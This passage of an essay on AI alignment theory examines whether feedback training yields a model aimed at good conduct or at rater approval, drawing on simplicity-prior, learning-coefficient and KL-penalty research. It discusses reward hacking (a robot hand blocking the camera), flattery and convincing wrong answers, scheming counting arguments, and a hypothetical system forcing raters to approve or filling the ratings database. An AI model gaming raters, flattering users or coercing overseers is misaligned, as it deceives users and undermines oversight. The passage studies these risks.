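Later theoretical work examines when a student can avoid its teacher's mistakes. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can outperform its teacher if its regularisation suits the true function better. A built-in preference among solutions can therefore correct flawed labels, as long as it favours the truth. Moniri and Hassani also describe a student that learns easy features from the teacher and relies on its own pretraining for hard ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers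 how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and proposes that this is possible because the two models have different knowledge.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its statistical framework, the student's prior knowledge and the supervisor's labels are both biased, and training a little on the labels does not lead to the right function however much data there is, because mixing two biased sources generally can't remove the bias. In training on human feedback, the pretrained concept of goodness may likewise be slightly wrong, and a reward model that avoided learning the raters' errors would then still keep its own.

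### Training against the copying of errors

Burns and colleagues got much better results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases the student fitted the true answers better than the labels it had trained on. However, none of their methods worked on every task, and a student confident in its own mistakes would presumably keep them.

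The student's activations also seemed to contain more information about the correct answers than its outputs did. On a selection of language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the pretrained student's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the student had trained on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, which was higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers. A student fine-tuned on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's activations.

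Another option is to discard the ratings most likely to be wrong. In 2021, Christiano proposed learning only from comparisons in which one answer is unambiguously worse, though he thought the idea still had many problems. This would move training towards the bottom row of the first table, where simplicity matters for longer. But the model would have to extend what it learned to cases that nobody had rated. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on the average puzzle but not on the hardest ones.

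### Copying a mistake and aiming at approval

A network can learn to exploit a rater's mistake without representing the rater. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network to grasp a ball with a robot hand, using people's judgements of video. The network learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, because this looked like a grasp and training reinforced the movements that people approved of. It probably had no concept of an observer, since it was trained from scratch, without any pretraining on human writing.

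Language models do have such concepts, which makes similar results harder to interpret. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, human-feedback training made wrong answers more convincing. The model may have learned to predict what a hurried evaluator would miss, or it may have learned only a way of writing that happened to get past evaluators. GPT-4o's flattery could be explained in the same two ways, so neither case shows that the model aims at approval.

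One way to tell the difference would be to change the audience without further training. For example, the prompt for the coffee plan could say that an accountant with a free afternoon will mark the answer.

| What training produced | Hurried rater | Careful accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness target | warns about cancellations | warns about cancellations |
| Rater-model target | praises the plan | warns about cancellations |
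| A habit of praising | praises the plan | praises the plan |

The test has weaknesses. A model might not believe the prompt, or its target might be the approval of the raters from its training, regardless of who is marking now. An assistant persona that is eager to please would also adapt to the accountant, so the test would not distinguish that persona from the rater-model target.

An automated scorer that checks code against a faulty test makes the same mistake every time, so exploiting it is more like the 175-rating example than the noisier ones. A model can learn to satisfy the faulty test without learning to seek people's approval, so it might still be frank about a business plan. A reward model is also an automated scorer, although it is trained on human ratings. It gives a particular answer the same score every time, so the random disagreement that slows the reward model's learning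 of human errors does little to slow the assistant's learning of those errors.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth expects a capable model to have a reasonable concept of human happiness and a concept of the process that produces its ratings. Wherever the two conflict in training, aiming at the ratings earns more reward, so he expects training to favour that aim. Tyre replies that a model early in training has no detailed idea of the rating process, so simpler aims, such as not hurting people, might form first and last until the end of training. He acknowledges that this requires the model to generalise by just the right amount, from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to respecting people's bodies, but not as far as "do whatever the raters reward". He also wonders whether the simpler aims would survive long training if no reward ever counts as evidence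 against aiming at the ratings.

Even a model that aims at the ratings could have one of several targets. Wentworth mentions the verdict of a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world, the verdict of the actual raters in their building, and the database entry that records their clicks. A powerful system with the second target might force the raters to press the approval button, and one with the third might fill the database with approvals. In ordinary training, all three targets lead to the same answers, including the same praise for the coffee plan. Systematic errors can rule out goodness as the target, but they don't distinguish between these three, so which one training selects may again depend on simplicity.

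## Whether neural networks favour simple functions

Simplicity arguments depend on a preference for short descriptions, which developers don't deliberately add. That preference could still arise if many more settings of a network's weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. A procedure that accepts any weights that fit the data would then usually end at weights that produce simple behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained from random weights to classify short strings of bits or small images.

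### Spare weights

A behaviour's parameter-space volume is the share of possible weight settings that produce it. In a network with 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, a behaviour might require particular values for 20 weights and be unaffected by the other 80. Then 2^80 of the 2^100 settings produce it, a share of 2^(−20). A behaviour that requires particular values for 60 weights has a share of 2^(−60), so randomly chosen settings would produce the first behaviour about a trillion times as often as the second. Real networks also have weights that can vary without affecting behaviour. For example, when a network multiplies a unit's output by zero, the weights that feed the unit can take any value.

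Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a general bound from the mathematics of program length to neural networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The function f is a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs, and P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen weights produce it. K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the highest possible probability by the same factor. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function with 20 bits of complexity has a probability of at most about one in a million, and one with 100 bits has a probability of at most about one in 10^30.

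The bound gives only an upper limit on a function's probability. If one target has a complexity of 20 bits and another 40, their limits are 2^(−20) and 2^(−40). But the simpler target could have a probability of only 2^(−60) because the network is bad at expressing it, and so could be the rarer of the two. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect most functions that turn up in random sampling to be near their limits, but a particular function could still be far below its own. They also acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that a network favours any functions at all. It implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple.

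### Boolean functions from random weights

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether neural networks favour simple functions by studying a network small enough for them to count its possible functions. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs, passed them through two layers of 40 units and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible lists, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced.

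Some functions came up again and again, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all were equally probable. The probabilities closely followed a rule in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. By this rule, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of draws, and the rarest is nearly 39 orders of magnitude less probable.

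The researchers estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure. This is related to zip-file compression and depends on how many new patterns appear when the 128 answers are read in order. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Several other complexity measures also correlated with probability, though they detected different regularities. Complexity and probability were also closely related in a larger network that classified images.

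Training differs from drawing weights at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed informally that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, samples roughly evenly from the weights that fit the training data. Later work compared how often training found each function with how often random weights that fit the same data produced it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues report in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025) that the two probabilities agreed to a first approximation for many datasets and architectures.

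### Weakening the preference

Earlier studies could not rule out that some other property of the networks made them generalise well, because researchers had no good way to change the preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues found they could weaken that preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider range in networks that use tanh as their activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output.

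They trained ten-layer networks of this kind on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set perfectly, so the data alone did not determine which one a network would learn. When the true function was simple, networks with a narrow range of initial weights did well. Networks with a range eight times as wide did much worse on the same functions, and a learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than guessing. When the true function was very complicated, all three did badly.

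The researchers changed the preference for simple functions and observed the effect, which is better evidence that the preference matters than a correlation would be. The experiment also shows that the preference isn't a fixed property of neural networks. It depended heavily on the initial weights in networks with the tanh activation function, but barely at all in networks with ReLU, another common activation function.

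The simplicity preference can also lead to the wrong function. In networks where it was strong, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the one that produced the labels. If good conduct were the intended function and something simpler fitted the same ratings, such a network might learn the simpler one.

Even if each simple function is much more probable than each complicated one, simple functions may still be unlikely as a group, because there are far fewer of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), all levels of complexity are about equally probable, which was nearly the case in the networks with a narrow range of initial weights. If the probability falls only as 2^(−αK), with α below 1, the total for each level is proportional to 2^((1−α)K), so it rises with complexity. With α = 0.9,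 a single 20-bit function is 2^72 times as probable as a single 100-bit function, but the 100-bit functions together are 256 times as probable as the 20-bit ones. In the networks with the widest range of initial weights, random weights mostly produced complicated functions, even though Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

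Like β, the exponent α measures the strength of the preference for short descriptions when two targets tie. The value near 1 in these experiments applies to Lempel-Ziv estimates for whole functions of seven inputs. If a pointer in a language model followed the same rule, that value would support the most extreme odds, such as 10^15 to 1 for a 50-bit lead, but nobody has shown that it does.

### The volume around a trained network

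No one can find a trained language model by drawing random weights, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure its volume another way in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's output probabilities have changed by a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and calculate the volume from the distances.

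The calculation is difficult because volume in N dimensions grows as the Nth power of distance. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. A sample of a few hundred or a few thousand directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones, so the estimate will probably be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often from directions where the weights matter less, using information that common training procedures already collect.

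Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initial weights for Pythia 31M, a very small language model, would land in the region around the trained model with a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. The 50 bits Carlsmith estimates for a pointer would change the probability by only 15 orders of magnitude out of 360 million. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes, so the method can't yet detect such a difference, even in a model this small.

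The researchers found a larger difference in volume when they trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each and "poisoned" one by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned classifier did worse on new ones and ended with a smaller volume. For much of training, however, its volume was larger, probably because the poisoning slowed its learning. Volume therefore has to be compared between networks that have learned the training data equally well.

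Scherlis and Belrose use the term "volume hypothesis" for the idea that volume largely determines what training finds. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that training samples weights with exactly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, which they think is probably false for real networks. Within a single low-loss region, gradient descent brings weights closer together much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it doesn't sample the region evenly. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a given region is proportional to its volume. Applying that version to the three targets would require knowing whether they occupy separate regions.

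### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Watanabe developed for models with redundant weights, describes how volume shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c,

V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ,

and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below c when w lies between −√c and √c, so the volume is proportional to c^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is proportional to c^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. When c falls by a factor of 10,000, the first range shrinks a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, a network with N weights has λ = N/2, and redundancy makes λ smaller.

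With n training examples, the data can distinguish average losses that differ by about 1/n, so the relevant volume is about n^(−λ). Bayes' rule also multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−n × loss). The total for the region around a solution is therefore about e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n.

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. If two solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller coefficient are n, the number of examples, raised to the difference between the coefficients. With a million examples and a difference of 5, the odds are (10^6)^5, or 10^30 to 1. With 33,000 examples, the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, the same difference gives odds of about 4 × 10^22 to 1.

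When raters make systematic errors, the simpler target's advantage is a fixed number of bits. Here the advantage grows logarithmically with the number of examples, n. In both cases, a difference in fit grows in proportion to n, so it eventually outweighs the advantage of simplicity. Suppose the coefficients differ by 5 and the solution with the larger coefficient has a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example. The simpler solution stays ahead until about 54,500 examples and then falls behind. At a million examples, the same difference in coefficients favours the simpler solution by odds of 10^30 to 1, but a loss advantage of only 0.00007 per example for the other solution would cancel those odds.

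### How the coefficient differs from program length

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the coefficient with the two-part code. Suppose Alice and Bob share a network architecture, and Alice wants to send Bob a function it can represent. They agree to use short codes for functions with a large volume, because she doesn't need to state their weights precisely. Urdshals and colleagues prove that such a code can be longer than the best possible code by only λ log n, apart from smaller terms. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their true distribution exactly.

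A function is simple in this sense if many settings of the given architecture's weights produce it, and such a function may not have a short Python program. Volume is also close to Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity", because it is the probability that random weights produce the function. But researchers can estimate volume without knowing which solution training favours, so they can test the claim that training favours functions with large volumes.

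The learning coefficient leaves out some differences in volume that could matter for the three targets. If one solution has a loss of w² and another has a loss of 2^20 × w², the range of weights that keeps the loss within any given limit is 1,024 times as wide for the first, which is a 10-bit advantage. But both solutions have λ = 1/2, because lowering the limit shrinks both ranges by the same factor. In the free energy, this advantage is part of the constant terms, which the formula leaves out. Two pointers that differ by 10 bits could differ in the same way, and even a perfect measurement of λ would then miss the difference.

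The coefficient also depends on the data used to calculate the loss. On ordinary prompts, a model that aims at good conduct and one that aims at approval give the same answers. Some low-loss weights near the first model may therefore give a model that would praise the coffee plan, since that tendency doesn't raise the loss on those prompts. The region's volume measures how many nearby settings fit the ratings, but only some of those settings may share the model's target. Measuring the volume of settings that share a target would require prompts on which the targets lead to different answers.

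For large models, researchers can estimate λ but can't check the estimate against a known true value. Urdshals and colleagues compared their estimates with how far they could compress Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a chosen amount. Models with a larger estimated λ tended to be harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This independent check makes the estimates more credible as a general measure of complexity, but the experiments did not compare two targets that fit the same data.

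### The optimiser's share

If volume explains most of the preference for simplicity, the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should matter little as long as it reaches a low loss. Scherlis and Belrose describe a 2022 test of this by Chiang and colleagues. One of the methods tested guesses random weights until a guess fits the training data. On very simple tasks, it generalised about as well as gradient descent. Such methods are infeasible for large networks, as the figure for Pythia 31M shows, so the comparison can't establish whether the same is true of language models.

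Other evidence suggests that the optimiser also has some effect. Adaptive optimisers, such as Adam, rescale the adjustment to each weight. They often train faster than ordinary gradient descent but generalise worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the rescaling partly undoes the advantage the architecture gives simple functions. If so, two developers using the same architecture and data could train models with different preferences by choosing different optimisers.

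Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples generalise. They expect optimisers to add further preferences, and think these probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4. They think the preference for simplicity in random weights may also be important in those models. It is still unknown which further preferences the optimiser adds and whether any of them concern the length of a description.

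### Functions, programs and weight settings

A dispute about scheming shows that the result of a counting argument depends heavily on what one counts. Carlsmith's report describes an argument that many different goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do so. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training should probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would make it nearly impossible for networks to generalise.

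Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the training problems. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. Based on a count of functions, we would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalise in practice. Belrose and Pope also point out that larger networks usually generalise better than smaller ones, even though they can represent more functions.

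Networks can also fit their training data without generalising. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Goldstein and colleagues, who poisoned networks until they classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Some of these networks had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. So ordinary training avoids bad solutions nearby, and counting every function equally can't explain why.

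In the discussion that followed, Hubinger rejected counting functions too. He meant to count either programs, with shorter ones counting for more, or settings of a network's weights. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so his version doesn't predict that networks fail to generalise. Another commenter explained why counting and simplicity can amount to the same argument. A short program leaves the remaining bits of a fixed-length string free, so more strings contain it, much as a simple function leaves more weights free. Carlsmith relies on a looser argument that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so he gives the possibility some weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this is not especially principled, and Belrose and Pope reply that people could once have made the same argument about networks failing to generalise.

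The choice of what to count also affects comparisons between the three targets. Suppose the goodness target has one version, which takes 20 bits as a program, and the rater-model target has 1,000 versions, which take 35 bits each. Suppose also that the architecture expresses good conduct awkwardly, so the goodness target has only 100 times the volume of a single version of the rater-model target.

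| What one counts | Goodness target | Rater-model target, all versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, equally weighted | 1 | 1,000 | rater-model target by 1,000 to 1 |
| Programs, weighted by 2^(−L) | 2^(−20) | 1,000 × 2^(−35) | goodness target by about 33 to 1 |
| Weight settings | 10^(−12) | 1,000 × 10^(−14) | rater-model target by 10 to 1 |

These numbers are invented, but each row is a legitimate way to count. The experiments on small networks favour the last row because they sample weights. But anyone who argues from weight settings needs to estimate the volumes, and neither side of the dispute did so for scheming or any other target.

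Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a goal in the sense these counts require. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots. If the dots in its pond are nearly always flies, they see no further fact about which of the two the frog aims at. In their view, training needs only to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. But people do ask assistants to comment on business plans, and the three targets can lead to different answers there. The question of which target training selects therefore remains, even if a target is only a summary of behaviour.

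Belrose and Pope mention an observed tendency of networks to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. They count this as evidence against scheming, since a schemer has to react sharply to subtle signs that it can escape. By similar reasoning, the tendency might favour a model that warns everyone about the missing cancellations over one that praises the plan to a hurried rater and criticises it to an accountant. But a model that praises every plan is just as consistent as one that warns everyone. It is also unclear whether small changes in a network's numerical inputs correspond to small changes in the meaning of a prompt.

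### From small networks to targets in a language model

The results on small networks make it plausible that training favours a general rule over a table of unrelated answers, but all three targets are general rules.

One obstacle to ranking the goodness target and the rater-model target by simplicity is that the difference between them may be tiny relative to the total complexity of the model. In the seven-input network, Mingard and colleagues could compare functions whose complexities differed by a large share of the total. Models with either target would both contain everything that pretraining taught about language and the world. If each took a billion bits to describe and the two differed by 20 bits, an error of one part in 100,000 in estimating their complexity would be 10,000 bits, or 500 times the difference.

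The starting point also matters. Random weights contain no concepts, so a simplicity preference measured from them applies to the full length of a function's description, whereas in feedback training only the addition to the pretrained model counts. The three targets' ranking by volume among random weights could therefore be reversed near the pretrained weights.

The closest small-network example of a choice between targets is a 2023 video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the network learned to collect it. "Go right" may well be the shorter rule for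 a network that sees only the screen, but the commenter reports no measurement of either rule's length or volume before training. The experiment shows that training can select an unintended target when two targets fit the training data equally well, and that a few examples in which the targets differ can be enough to change the result.

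## How feedback training departs from a simplicity prior

Most of the small networks in those experiments started from random weights and learned from correct answers. An assistant starts from a pretrained model and, in the reinforcement-learning stage, learns from scores for its own replies. This stage has an explicit prior, because the KL penalty favours replies that were already probable under the starting model. But that prior is over replies rather than targets, and the other influences on the outcome have little to do with description length.

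### The optimum under a KL penalty

A model that training rewards without any penalty does best by giving its highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The KL penalty prevents it. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving reply y to some prompt, and π(y) the new model's. Training then maximises

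J(π) = (average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where r(y) is the reward and KL(π, π₀) is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) under π. Here β is the weight of the penalty. (Earlier, it measured how strongly training favours short descriptions.)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of which probabilities are best. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into J in place of the reward, the starting probabilities cancel:

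J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

For example, a user asks why a loop in a program never ends. The starting model gives the right explanation 20% of the time, gives a wrong one 50% of the time, and rambles the other 30%. The right explanation gets a reward of 2, and the other responses get 0.

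| β | Right explanation | Wrong explanation | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

A smaller β lets the reward change the odds more. The wrong explanation and the rambling earn the same reward, so they keep their original odds of five to three at every value of β.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In one of their examples, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimum is then what the starting model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. The prior can also be expressed in bits, since −log₂ π₀(y) is the code length of a reply under the starting model. A reply whose code is 10 bits longer than another's needs about 6.9β more reward to end up equally probable.

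Training may not reach this optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

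### Why the penalty cannot choose a target

Both terms of J are averages over the training prompts. On those prompts, a model with the goodness target and a model with the rater-model target give the same replies with the same probabilities, so they get the same reward and the same penalty for any value of β. The two models would differ on the coffee plan, but it is not a training prompt and does not affect either term. The optimum is a unique set of probabilities for replies to the training prompts, but many networks can produce those probabilities and still behave differently on other prompts.

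The formula doesn't imply that post-training works exactly like conditioning on evidence about a character. That is a hypothesis about how networks generalise. If it were true, the characters' original probabilities would determine how the model replies to the coffee plan.

In practice, the tie might not be exact. A model that aims at approval might add a compliment to every shortened email. If the starting model rarely did so, the compliments would increase the penalty. The penalty would then favour the target that led to wording more typical of the starting model, which might not be the target with the shorter description.

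Developers could also apply the penalty to prompts that nobody has rated, as Soligo and Turner did to keep bad medical advice from spreading to other fields. If the coffee plan were among those prompts, the penalty would favour whichever target kept the reply closest to the starting model's. If that model flattered people about their business plans, the penalty would help preserve the flattery.

### A preference for staying close

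Reinforcement learning seems to favour small changes in output even without a penalty for large ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL term, and they compared the results with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost many of theirs.

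Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and accepted any digit of the right parity as an answer. For a picture of a 4, the answers 2, 4 and 8 all earned full reward. Many ways of assigning probabilities to the digits therefore earned the same reward, and reinforcement learning tended towards those closest to the network's original probabilities.

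Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts by answering "4" 50% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd digit the other 30%. Dropping the odd answers and keeping the others in proportion gives "4" 71% of the time and "2" 29%, at a KL divergence of 0.36 from the starting distribution. Always answering "2" would earn the same reward at a divergence of 1.61. "Always 2" is arguably the simpler rule, but it is further from where the network started.

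Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this preference to training on the model's own outputs, which gradually shifts probability among replies the model already gives. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that forgetting is reduced because of training on the model's own outputs, not because of the KL term. It reports that imitation can have a similar effect if researchers keep updating the examples with new outputs from the model being trained.

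The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot on other tasks, explaining 96% of the variation in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Lambert calls this surprising because the measurement uses no data from the forgotten tasks. The size of the change in the weights, which can naturally be expressed in bits, did not consistently predict forgetting. So there is some reason to expect a model trained by reinforcement learning to respond to the coffee plan much as it did before. If the contractors' sample answers had taught it to be frank, it might remain frank, even if flattery had a shorter description.

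### Replies the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces, so training can fail to select a target with a short description because the behaviour it requires never appears. For example, the rule "ask what the user is worried about before giving advice" is only ten words long, and raters might rate the behaviour highly. Suppose the starting model opens this way once in a million replies. If the reward divided by β is 20 for such an opening and zero for every other, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 99.8%. But a model that answers each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts once has only about a 3% chance of producing the opening at all, so in about 97% of runs training never rewards it.

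Training on sample answers can get around this limit, because imitation raises the probability of replies that the model would almost never have written. The limit also weakens in longer runs. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts while learning to reason by reinforcement learning. In that many attempts, the one-in-a-million opening would have a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once.

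Sampling may also affect which of the three targets training selects. All three lead to the same email, but different computations can produce it, and the reward strengthens whichever ones contributed to the reply. If the starting model writes the email by simulating a helpful character and never predicts the rater's verdict, training can strengthen the persona but has no rater-predicting procedure to strengthen. This would give the persona target an early advantage even if its description were no shorter than the others. Studies of persona directions only partly show whether models begin post-training this way.

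### How many bits feedback carries

A comparison between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. A ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders and carries up to 4.6 bits, and a ranking of nine has 362,880 and carries up to 18.5. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings, of up to nine answers each, therefore contained at most about 610,000 bits. If specifying good conduct from scratch took a million bits, the rankings could not have supplied them all, and much of the detail would have had to come from pretraining.

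Reinforcement learning gives the model even less information. Counting one bit for each right-or-wrong reward, Thinking Machines put their run on MATH, a set of competition problems, at 320,000 bits, from about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts come to 5.3 million bits. Imitation gives the model information with every word or word fragment, so Thinking Machines estimate that it supplies about 1,000 times as much information for the same amount of text when replies are thousands of words or fragments long. A reward model's score can carry more than one bit, but the information it adds about the raters' choices comes from their rankings.

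*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling given such figures. Part of the answer may be that the number of bits limits how finely feedback can select, but not how much the selection changes behavior. For example, one bit is enough to select between two characters who would answer thousands of questions differently.

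Choosing among 1,024 possible targets takes at least ten error-free comparisons, each ruling out half of the remaining candidates. If raters depart from their shared verdict 16% of the time, as InstructGPT's rate of agreement suggested, each comparison provides at most 0.37 bits of information about that verdict, and the minimum rises to 28 comparisons. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings far exceeded that number. However, a comparison on which two targets make the same prediction gives no information about which of them is right.

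### When an early solution blocks a simpler one

Carlsmith doubts that we can predict the outcome of training without considering the path it takes. One reason for doubt is how reinforcement learning calculates its updates. Common methods compare each reply's reward with the average for the same prompt. If 12 of 16 replies get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.75. Training then makes the 12 good replies more likely, with a weight of 0.25, and the four bad ones less likely, with a weight of 0.75. Once all 16 replies get a reward of 1, every difference is zero and the reward stops changing the model.

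An assistant might learn a set of separate habits, such as praising plans, correcting sums and apologising when challenged. If these habits received full reward on every training prompt, a single aim that produced the same replies would receive no more. The reward would then no longer steer the model towards the single aim, even if that aim took fewer bits to describe.

*Physics of RL* studies this kind of competition with a simple mathematical model. A reward-seeker, in this account, habitually reasons about how to earn reward and then acts on that reasoning. The alternative is a "local skill", a habit that works in one training environment but may not carry over to others. If the model reasons about reward with probability p, then

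expected reward = p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L,

where s_R is its average reward when it does so and s_L its average reward when it doesn't. The post lets p and the two skills rise along S-shaped curves, and each moves at a rate that depends on how much it improves the expected reward.

Suppose a model seeks reward with probability p = 0.001, succeeds with probability s_R = 0.9 when it does, and succeeds with probability s_L = 0.5 when it uses the local skill instead. If all three probabilities are equally easy to change through training, the push on p is p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L), or about 0.0004. The push on the local skill is (1 − p) × s_L × (1 − s_L), or about 0.25, which is about 625 times as strong. The local skill may therefore come to succeed as often as reward-seeking long before reward-seeking is common, which would remove the advantage that made p grow.

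A wider range of training environments can change the result. If reasoning about reward carries over between environments and local habits do not, each new environment further reinforces reasoning about reward. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to prevail. Generality, which often goes with a short description, helped by an amount that depended on how common reward-seeking was at the start and on the range of tasks. The post cautions against taking the details too seriously, because the simulations used equations instead of training language models.

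### What selection rewards and what the prior favours

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) separates the question of which behaviour training selects from the question of which internal cause of that behaviour the model ends up with. Simplicity arguments tend to conflate the two. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the method as tracing the consequences of a "cognitive pattern", meaning a piece of the model's reasoning or motivation. A pattern counts as fit if the actions it causes in training give it influence over the model's behaviour in deployment.

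Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three families of patterns that can be about equally fit. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being selected. Schemers seek selection only as a means to their long-term aims. Kludges combine many narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. All three behave almost identically during training, so which one emerges depends on other properties that Redwood Research calls "implicit priors".

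Fitness-seekers and schemers are simple in that each has a single goal for every situation, which may help them because training reinforces a widely used pattern more often. But a schemer also needs to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its long-term goal. Training never makes use of that check, so the check may weaken. A kludge has a longer description, though each of its parts may be easy to learn.

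The rater-model target closely resembles fitness-seeking, and the patchwork assistant is a kludge. The goodness target can be just as fit, as long as raters never penalize good advice. Systematic rating errors change what selection rewards, whereas a short pointer or a persona that is active from the first reply changes only the prior.

Training can reward two very similar aims equally. Redwood Research compares a model that seeks reward for a whole episode with one that seeks the return on its current action, meaning the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting for less. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, and the two aims then recommend the same actions. Giving separate rewards along the way could make the two aims recommend different actions. Developers may therefore be able to break the tie by changing the design of the training, without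 knowing which aim is simpler.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the original account of the behavioural selection model left out the effect of a model's own reflection on its motives, which might be the dominant influence, and many concrete ways motives could arise.

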